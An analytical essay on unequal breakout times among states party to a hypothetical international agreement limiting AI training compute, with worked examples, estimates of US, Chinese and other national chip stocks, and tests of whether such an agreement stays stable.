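# Unequal breakout times among the parties to an AI agreement, and whether the agreement can be stable

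## Breakout time, and why it differs between the parties to one agreement

Breakout time is how long a party to an agreement would need, after deciding to break it, to reach the capability that the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the forbidden capability is a bomb or enough material for one. Negotiators use breakout time to judge how much warning they would get, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that country's breakout time at about a year. People who study how states might limit artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the term because a state that promises not to build a very powerful AI system could change its mind, and it would still have its engineers, its data centres and most of what else it needed to build one.

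Developers produce current AI systems by training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training runs on specialised chips that differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same computing power. One H100-equivalent running for a month at 40 per cent utilisation does about 10^21 FLOP, or one chip-month. Dividing the chip-months needed to train a forbidden system by the number of H100-equivalents a state has gives a crude first estimate of its breakout time in months. This estimate leaves out researchers, algorithms and the months of preparation before a large training run, but it is enough to show how the quantities are related.

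### The margin

Whether a breakout time is long enough depends on everybody else. Detection time is how long the other parties need to notice a violation and be confident of it. Response time is how long they then need to decide and to act with effect. What remains after subtracting both is the margin:

margin = breakout time − detection time − response time

Suppose a state could reach the forbidden capability in 20 months using only what it can hide, and the other parties would need 12 months to be sure of the violation and 3 more to act. The margin is 20 − 12 − 3 = 5 months. If the state needed only 10 months, the margin would be −5 months, and the others would become confident of the violation two months after the state had succeeded.

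In that definition, a protest note does not count as acting with effect, and neither do sanctions that take two years to hurt. Sometimes the other parties can act with effect only by breaking out too. The relevant measure is then the head start, which is the difference between two parties' breakout times. It is the lead that one of them gains if both break out at once.

The margin also depends on how quickly a party can detect a violation. A country with good satellites and a large intelligence service may detect one in three months, while a smaller country may learn of it from press reports a year later. Two parties to the same agreement can therefore have different margins against the same violator.

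### Open and covert breakout

A state can break an agreement in two ways. In an open breakout, it leaves the agreement publicly and puts all its resources into the forbidden project. In a covert breakout, it formally stays in the agreement and works in secret with whatever resources it can hide. Open breakout is faster, but the others see it at once, while a state breaking out covertly can make progress before they detect it.

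A state can be quick to break out in secret but slow to break out openly, or the reverse, because the two draw on different chips. Declared chips are those a state has reported to the other parties and opened to their checks. The rest are hidden, and only these can be used in secret. Suppose the hypothetical state from the example above, B, has 100,000 H100-equivalents, half of them hidden, while a richer state, A, has a million, only 20,000 of them hidden. Suppose also that the forbidden system takes 10^27 FLOP, or a million chip-months, and that, as before, the detection time for secret work is 12 months and the response time is 3 months.

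| | Breakout time | Detection time | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open | 1 month | 0 | 3 months | −2 months |
| A, covert | 50 months | 12 months | 3 months | 35 months |
| B, open | 10 months | 0 | 3 months | 7 months |
| B, covert | 20 months | 12 months | 3 months | 5 months |

A would break out nine months faster than B in the open, but B would break out 30 months faster than A in secret. Anyone who judged the agreement by chip totals would see A's advantage and miss B's. Since the party that breaks the agreement picks the route, the margin that matters for each party is its smallest one, which is on the open route for A and the covert route for B.

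B can do better still by combining the two. It works in secret for 12 months and completes 600,000 chip-months. When the others catch it, it openly adds its declared chips and finishes the remaining 400,000 chip-months in four months. The others need three months to respond, so the margin is one month rather than the apparent five.

Real states won't fit either type neatly, but they can resemble one or the other. A country whose AI industry sells cloud computing from well-known data centres has most of its chips where others can find them. A country that has smuggled chips in, or makes its own in factories that outsiders can't count, may have a modest number of chips but a large share of them hidden.

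### The kind of agreement at issue

The agreements in question limit one or more of the inputs to powerful AI systems: the computation used for training, the chips that anyone may hold, or the research that anyone may do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the full text of a draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. It would also require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

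The ban begins at a thousand chip-months, which a thousand H100-equivalents would reach in a month. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a little over five years, although they would pass the lower threshold in under three weeks. This suggests a reason for the limit of 16. A group that small can do something worth monitoring, but it can't reach the banned scale in any useful time unless many such groups pool their work.

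The ban's threshold is close to the training compute of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both just over the threshold. They deliberately set it low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. They also expect 10^24 FLOP to yield more capable models over time, as algorithms and data improve.

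A state can therefore violate such an agreement well before it breaks out. A state that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP has violated the draft but may still be a long way from superintelligence. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the state reaches the capability that the parties fear, and the thresholds exist to keep that time long. Unfortunately, nobody can measure how far away that capability is. But breakout time shrinks for every party as the best permitted models improve, and it shrinks faster if those models can help build their successors.

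Suppose three parties join the same agreement. The first, with the most chips and the strongest researchers, could have the forbidden capability within weeks of deciding to build it. The second would need a year and the third many years. The first can rely on the agreement because the others would have to cheat for a long time before they became dangerous to it. The third can rely on it only as far as it trusts the first, since a few weeks is probably too little time for anyone to respond. The second is in the most awkward position, because it is exposed to the first and also worries it.

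Scher and colleagues give rough estimates of such gaps as of late 2025. If the United States alone paused, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the next closest actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are catch-up times, which assume that the leader stands still while the follower keeps working, so they aren't breakout times. They do suggest that the gap between the first two countries was then a matter of months, and the gap to the rest a matter of years.

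### What governments have agreed so far

As of late November 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have announced no limits on training, chips or research.

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington followed directly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported two results of the summit from the White House fact sheet: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI and due to meet again by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents. It was unclear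 which incidents would qualify, or what each side would have to tell the other.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and Washington's lead official on relations with China, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out.

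Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the main result was an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), there was no further detail on what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

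The most definite commitment concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted on 28 November. The understanding governs how states use AI systems and doesn't limit how powerful a system they may train. Neither government seems to have published an account of a November session of the dialogue separate from the summit.

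The United States unilaterally limits China's access to computation. It licenses the AI chips that China may buy. On 16 November its Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times reported. Such controls probably lengthen China's breakout time, but China gets no promise in return. They also give China a reason to build up its own chip industry, as Trump conceded when he said of the Chinese that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". An outsider would find that industry's output harder to count than imports from Nvidia.

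### Why each side fears the other's advantage

American officials describe the US lead in AI as a form of protection. Bessent argued that US laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers already use in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the same interview he judged China to be "probably many years behind" in chips. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A common ceiling on training would stop the leading country while the other caught up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal, and accept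 it because they think a race would be worse.

China's public position is friendlier to common rules. Foreign minister Wang Yi called in October for the two countries to discuss globally applicable standards (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). But Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, sees the American approach as an attempt to manage the risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). The same article contains the argument that nuclear talks among China, Russia and the United States are neither fair nor realistic at this stage, since China's arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. Beijing has not, in these accounts, made that argument about AI chips, but it would apply almost unchanged. A freeze on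 chip stocks at present levels would leave the United States with the larger stock and the faster open breakout.

The United States fears losing its lead gradually while everyone obeys the cap. China's main fear is that the United States, with more chips, could pull ahead as soon as the agreement failed. Each also shares the other's fear to a lesser degree, since Washington would have to worry about hidden Chinese chips and Beijing about being stuck for years with fewer. A cap that bound the United States more tightly would ease China's fear but worsen the American one, which is a large part of why it is so hard to agree on "the same rule for everyone", even as a principle.

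States further behind have less to lose from a ceiling on training that they couldn't reach anyway, and their complaint is about access to AI. Xi, courting them in July, warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". On 20 November Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, many of these countries would have access to fewer chips, and their breakout times would be longer. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China as the only members of the council that governs the agreement. They would bring in other states by offering security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would use economic sanctions where the offers failed.

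## Estimating each state's breakout time from chips, factories, cloud access and talent

To tell whether a state is weeks, a year or many years from a forbidden capability, an analyst has to decide how much computation the capability needs and then count the chips that could do it. The procedure starts with that amount of computation, W, in FLOP. The analyst counts the chips the state could command on the day it decides to break out and adds those it could make or import while the breakout lasts. The last input is the set-up time, which is how long the state needs before its main training run can start. Then:

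breakout time = set-up time + W / (chips × output per chip)

As in the earlier example, W is 10^27 FLOP and each chip does 10^21 FLOP a month, so the second term, in months, is one million divided by the number of chips. State A has more chips than it did in that example, B still has 100,000, and C is a small state with hardly any.

| | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Set-up time | Computing time | Breakout time |
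|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 million | 1 month | 0.2 months | 1.2 months |
| B | 100,000 | 3 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| C | 5,000 | a few months | 200 months | over 16 years |

A's head start over B is just under 12 months. Doubling each state's chips would shorten B's breakout time by five months but A's by only three days, because A spends nearly all of its breakout time on set-up. Once a state has enough chips, it gains more from preparing well than from buying more of them.

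Chips that arrive during the breakout complicate the division, because they contribute only from the month they arrive. If a state starts with N chips and adds p more each month, it has done N × t + p × t²/2 chip-months after t months. If C has a factory that makes 1,000 H100-equivalents a month, it reaches a million chip-months after 40 months instead of 200. The same factory would save B only about two weeks. C would need to have the factory already, because extra chip-making capacity takes years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Imports are less dependable. Once a state breaks out openly, its suppliers will probably stop selling to it, so chips still on order would add little to its total.

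Set-up means taking chips away from their current work, connecting enough of them for one large run, collecting data and testing code. Evidence exists only for the hardware part. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to go from delivery to paying use. By late 2025 CoreWeave was describing that time in weeks. The one month for A and three for B are roughly in line with these figures. A government that first had to take over private data centres could need longer.

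### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a breakout as a single successful training run. In practice, developers run many experiments before the final run. If the experiments take twice as much computation as the run, the total is 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and A needs 1.6 months while B needs 33. The formula also leaves out data and failed runs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, as Epoch AI recounts in its report on Huawei. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A state that had the same trouble during a breakout would lose months that the formula doesn't count. The formula also assumes that every state gets equal results from each FLOP, although some have better algorithms.

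The largest error is probably in W. A's head start over B is three months if W is 10^26 FLOP and 100 months if W is 10^28. One way to choose a value is to extrapolate from existing models. The computation in leading training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. If the capability requires two more years of such growth, W would be about 18 times the computation in the largest run so far. No one can check a guess like that in advance, so it makes sense to run the calculation with several values of W and see which conclusions hold for all of them.

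### How many chips each state has

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million of these were running, depending on whether installation takes one quarter or two. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Google and others are adding several million more, which would bring the world total to roughly 50 million by the end of the year. This total is uncertain, since most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

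Customs records and production data show that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the chips' computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, puts the American share at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many were weak. For a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, shares of 72 and 10 per cent come to about 36 million in the United States and 5 million in China.

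Counting chips by owner or user instead of location can give different shares. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly the same as the American share by location, but mostly by coincidence, since these companies keep chips in many countries and other companies keep chips in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. Most leading developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

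China's share moves most between methods. It was 15 per cent in May 2025 in Epoch AI's tally of large clusters, against three-quarters for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound, because China discloses so little. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead added up every source it could find and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

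| Source of China's chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |

The total is 14 per cent of the 20 million chips then sold worldwide, or 9 per cent without the rented chips. Much of the disagreement between estimates of 10 and 15 per cent may depend on whether analysts count chips that Chinese companies use in Malaysia. The number of smuggled chips is the hardest part to estimate, and Epoch AI puts it between 290,000 and 1.6 million through 2025.

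Some published tallies are not comparable with these. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China's official figure for June 2025 was 788 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, or about 800,000 H100s. A comment from King's College London gives China 400,000 petaflops in summer 2025, which would rank it seventh in the world, behind India, and gives the United States 39.7 million. An H100 does about one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so the American figure would mean nearly 40 million H100s, twice what the whole world had bought by the end of that year. The tally probably mixes units or includes unbuilt data centres.

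Even a perfect count in H100-equivalents would be slightly misleading, because the unit compares chips by their peak speed on paper. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, as ChinaTalk explains. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77 of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to McGuire. The conversion therefore overstates a stock of 910Cs by more than a quarter.

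For an open breakout, the count by location is the best starting point, since a government can take over a data centre on its own territory no matter who owns it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, which matters more in peacetime. For a covert breakout, the relevant number is how many chips the state could redirect without an owner, landlord or foreign intelligence service noticing, and none of these tallies includes it.

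### What China can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC is the country's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million much stronger chips. In H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, though it could be as high as 6 per cent within the range of uncertainty.

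Memory is the tightest constraint. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends will use HBM made in China. Half of the total will use slower memory, and the rest depend on smuggled HBM and on a foreign stockpile that Chinese firms built up before the American export controls of December 2024. In Epoch's model, the stockpile runs out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

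Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, is a longer-term limit. Export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past a process equivalent to 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, already fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. SMIC also wastes more silicon. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that 26 per cent of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, against 90 per cent at TSMC.

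McGuire reached a similar view of Huawei in December 2025, while arguing against the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. He made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would equal only 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The US Commerce Department had put China's 2025 production at only 200,000 chips, a quarter of McGuire's figure for Huawei, but Huawei's share is in single figures on either estimate.

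The dissenters mostly dispute the number of processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this estimate conservative. If all of that capacity went to Ascend, it would yield tens of millions of processor dies a year. Huawei is also building three factories of its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the newsletter Geopolitechs. But AI chips also need memory, and McGuire notes that SemiAnalysis expected the HBM shortage to limit output to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025.

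A better objection is that China is only one product generation behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *Escape Velocity*, from the technology consultancy Futurum. It says that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is shipping an equivalent of the 2024 standard in 2026. This may be true and still not help much if CXMT can make the memory only in small quantities. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable HBM is 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, narrowing to 11 times in 2028. Huawei's output therefore depends largely on how fast CXMT can expand. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year.

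Breakout time depends more on how many chips Huawei can make than on whether it can compete with Nvidia, which is the subject of most of this debate. Even a tiny share of Nvidia's output can be a lot of chips. Huawei's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents a year is about 73,000 a month. If state B had factories with that output, it would finish its computing in 4 months instead of 10, shortening its breakout time from 13 months to 7. An agreement that cut China's chip stock to state B's level but left its factories running would have to allow for this shorter breakout time.

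Imports could increase China's computing power faster than its own factories can. McGuire calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make in any single year before 2028 or 2029. The United States also depends on foreign production, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips largely in Taiwan. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

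### Chips on someone else's soil

Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing power abroad, particularly in South-East Asia, where ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a large cluster that Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, by November 2026 rented chips made up about a fifth of China's total supply and a third of the supply that could train the most advanced models. The rented chips in that third were equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. If the same chips make up the fifth, the total supply is equivalent to about 6 million H100s, with just under 5 million of them in China, which fits the 5 million implied by the customs data.

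In its April article, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. The November account is more convincing. The heavy communication in a training run happens inside the cluster, so the distance to Beijing shouldn't matter much. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese laboratories can only rent or smuggle those chips.

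Rented chips would do almost nothing to shorten an open breakout, because the cloud provider can cut off access the same day. They could shorten a covert breakout a lot if the provider doesn't know what its customer is doing. Providers also disclose little about their customers. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies based in China, none would answer.

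The American rule of 16 November is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents, and providers that already do so have 90 days to get one. A cluster of 760 chips would take about 110 years to perform 10^27 FLOP, but a state could rent many such clusters under different names. For now the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese firms can still rent chips there. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

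A host state, unlike a tenant, has its police and army where the chips are, even if it owns few of them. In 2025 the United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equal in processing power to half of Huawei's production in China that year, according to McGuire. At about 2.5 H100s each, that is close to 90,000 H100-equivalents. The Emirati company G42 and several American firms planned a much larger campus in Abu Dhabi, with 5 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that it would hold 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030. A first part, built for OpenAI, would account for about 2.5 million. Trump's November announcement about data centres abroad puts these plans in doubt.

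If State C hosted 500,000 chips for foreign companies and seized them, its breakout time would fall from more than 16 years to about eight months, including six months of set-up, and it would overtake B. Everyone would see the seizure, though, and C might struggle to run the chips. The foreign engineers could leave, and the manufacturer could refuse repairs and software updates, as Nvidia reportedly does for clusters of smuggled chips.

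Chips that an American company owns in Abu Dhabi could shorten either the American breakout time or the Emirati one, but not both. An agreement that counts chips only by owner would miss the host's option to seize them, while one that counts only by location would miss the owner's ability to use them unless the host seizes them.

### Where the researchers are

A strong team shortens the set-up and avoids failed runs. It can also reduce W, but here W is the same for every state, so talent affects only the set-up time.

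China does not look short of researchers. McGuire says that it equals or surpasses the United States in research talent and algorithmic innovation, and that the American advantage rests on computing power alone. That view strengthens the case for export controls, which he supports, but other evidence points the same way. China leads in the number of AI papers and citations and holds around 74 per cent of recently granted AI patents, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). But papers and patents are weak evidence of the skill that matters here, which is keeping a training run going for weeks on 100,000 chips. The companies that know how to do this don't publish much about it.

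Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States leads China by about six and a half months in AI capabilities. American developers have roughly 16 times the training computation of Chinese ones, which on its own would imply a lead of about 13 months. The think tank attributes the smaller estimated lead to distillation, in which Chinese laboratories train their models on the outputs of American ones. Distillation would not help a Chinese laboratory break out towards a capability that no one had reached, because there would be no model to distil. The laboratory would therefore be slower than its record suggests.

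Researchers can move much faster than factories. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta in late 2025, and a government could try the same. Many leading researchers in American laboratories grew up and first studied in China, and some have gone back. An open breakout would probably speed up such moves, but their direction is hard to predict because some researchers would return home to help, some would refuse to work on the project, and governments would bar others as security risks. Gulf states depend more than the United States or China on foreigners to run their largest sites.

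One month of set-up seems reasonable for a state whose laboratories already train the largest models, and three months for a state with capable laboratories but mixed and less reliable hardware. A state that would have to seize its chips and recruit its staff might need six months or more. These estimates are untested judgements.

### Electric power

China is well ahead in electricity. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan, who expects energy to decide the contest between them. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028.

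China needs the extra power because its chips use more of it for the same amount of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Five million H100-equivalents at Horinger's rate would take more than 10 gigawatts. China can probably spare that, because Heffernan estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than a tenth of the country's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

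Electricity supply has little effect on a breakout that lasts only a few months, because chips that are already running have power. It matters more if the state has to move its chips to one site, or if the breakout lasts long enough for new chips to make up much of the total. In both cases China would find it easier to supply the power.

### Rough breakout times for five states

The table uses two values of W because 10^27 FLOP is a small amount of computation for the chips that the United States and China now have. All the chips in China could do it in about six days, and all those in the United States in less than one day. At 10^29 FLOP, or 100 million chip-months, the difference in chips begins to have a noticeable effect on breakout time.

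| | Chips on its soil (H100-equivalents) | Assumed set-up time | Breakout time, W = 10^27 | Breakout time, W = 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36 million | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months |
| China | 5 million | 3 months | 3 months | 23 months |
| United Arab Emirates | 90,000, from the planned 2025 sale | 6 months | 17 months | over 90 years |
| France | 1.3 million, at one site planned for 2028 | 6 months | 7 months | 7 years |
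| India | 1.1 million, at one site planned for 2027 | 6 months | 7 months | 8 years |

All of these figures are rough, and some are more reliable than others. The American and Chinese figures are estimates for the end of 2026. The French and Indian figures come from Epoch AI's list of announced projects and describe what those countries could do if the sites were built. China has about as many chips as A in the running example, and with that one sale the Emirates would have about as many as B.

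At the lower W, the American head start over China is two months and comes entirely from the assumed set-up times, so a more careful chip count wouldn't change it. At the higher W, the head start is 19 months, and the details of China's chip stock matter much more. Adding Huawei's present output cuts China's breakout time from 23 months to about 21. But on ChinaTalk's figures, perhaps only 2.4 million of the chips in China are in clusters fit for the largest runs, and with those alone China would need nearly four years.

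The American row assumes that the government could use every chip in the country for one project. Most of those chips belong to companies with paying customers, and many are running finished models. If the US government could commandeer only a tenth of the country's chips, it would need about 29 months at the higher W, longer than China would need if its government took all of its chips.

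## Testing whether an agreement holds when one party is weeks away and another years

Suppose states A, B and C have signed an agreement and have the same breakout times as before. If one breaks it, the others need three months to detect the violation and four more to respond. To judge whether the agreement will last, an analyst can check whether any state gains by cheating in secret, who wins if the agreement collapses and everyone sprints, and whether any state fears the others enough to strike first or leave.

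| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 1.2 months | 13 months | over 16 years |
| Margin if it cheats in secret | −5.8 months | 6 months | about 16 years |
| Place in an open sprint | first | 11.8 months behind A | over 16 years behind A |
| Reason to strike first or leave | weak | strong | strong, but it lacks the means |

### Cheating, sprinting and striking first

The margins in the table assume the worst case, in which each state can secretly turn all of its chips to the forbidden project. A would finish almost two months before the others were confident that it had started. B would still be six months from finishing when the others acted.

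Inspectors can improve A's margin a lot. If they can account for all but 100,000 of A's five million chips, A's secret project takes 11 months and its margin is 4 months. The margin turns negative once A can hide more than about 167,000 chips, or 3 per cent of its stock. B would have to hide 250,000 chips for its margin to turn negative, and it owns only 100,000. An inspection system that loses track of one chip in twenty is therefore adequate for B but not for A.

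Inspectors can't help against an open breakout, in which A's margin is −2.8 months and B's is 9 months.

In an open sprint A beats B by 11.8 months, and B can't win even by cheating first. If B started in secret, A would notice after three months. Even if A then spent four months deciding what to do, it would finish 8.2 months after B began, almost five months before B.

Scholars disagree about what A would gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, but point out that this would take a sudden leap in military capability and a way to defeat other states' nuclear deterrents. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that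 any AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. An attacker could never test a disarming strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, A's head start would bring it wealth and conventional strength, but A still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed B. This argument doesn't apply to C if C has no nuclear weapons.

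A has little reason to strike first, because it can overtake B after detecting a violation. B can't do the same, because by the time it is confident that A has cheated, A has already succeeded. Leaving the agreement to race doesn't help B either, since it would lose by almost a year. B can change the outcome only by damaging A's project early.

Katzke and Futerman think a trailing state might take that risk if it believed it could contain the war that followed. The attack could be a cyber operation, a conventional strike or even a tactical nuclear one. They cite a war game in which the runners-up in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful. They argue that leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that an attack might not stop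 the project. They also find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless activity. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

In this example A's sprint lasts about five weeks, so B would probably not have time to see such evidence and act on it. If B strikes, it has to strike on suspicion, perhaps while A is still complying. The beliefs of B's leaders about A then matter as much as A's capabilities, as Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: defend or hide it, threaten retaliation, or reassure and reward the potential attacker. Hiding is a poor choice for a state that has signed an agreement, because inspectors can't check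 the sites it hides from B's missiles.

The same checks give a mixed result for the United States and China, using the rough breakout times worked out above. If the forbidden capability takes 10^27 FLOP, the American margin is −6 months and the Chinese margin is −4 months. If it takes 10^29 FLOP, the American margin is −3 months and the Chinese margin is 16 months. The United States fails the secrecy check in both cases, but only if we assume its government could use every chip in the country without others noticing.

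### Three views of what the margins must be

One view is that the parties' breakout times must be about equal. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* contains an older version of this view about nuclear weapons, that a disarmament scheme would be unacceptable if it gave states with hidden weapons an extraordinary advantage over the rest. Equality appeals to negotiators, and it removes the incentive to sprint, since nobody would win by much.

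Equal margins help only if they are also long enough. If B acquired A's chips and know-how, both margins would be −5.8 months, and either state could finish before the other noticed. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a close race is itself dangerous, because neither side has time to spare for safety. B's margin of 6 months and C's of 16 years are very unequal, but the difference threatens no one.

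On another view, the agreement holds only if the shortest margin is positive. It fails this standard because A's margin is negative, whatever the margins of B and C. For it to pass, A's breakout time would have to rise above seven months, or the others would have to detect and respond in under five weeks. This is the right standard for anyone who believes that a single successful breakout would be a disaster for everyone.

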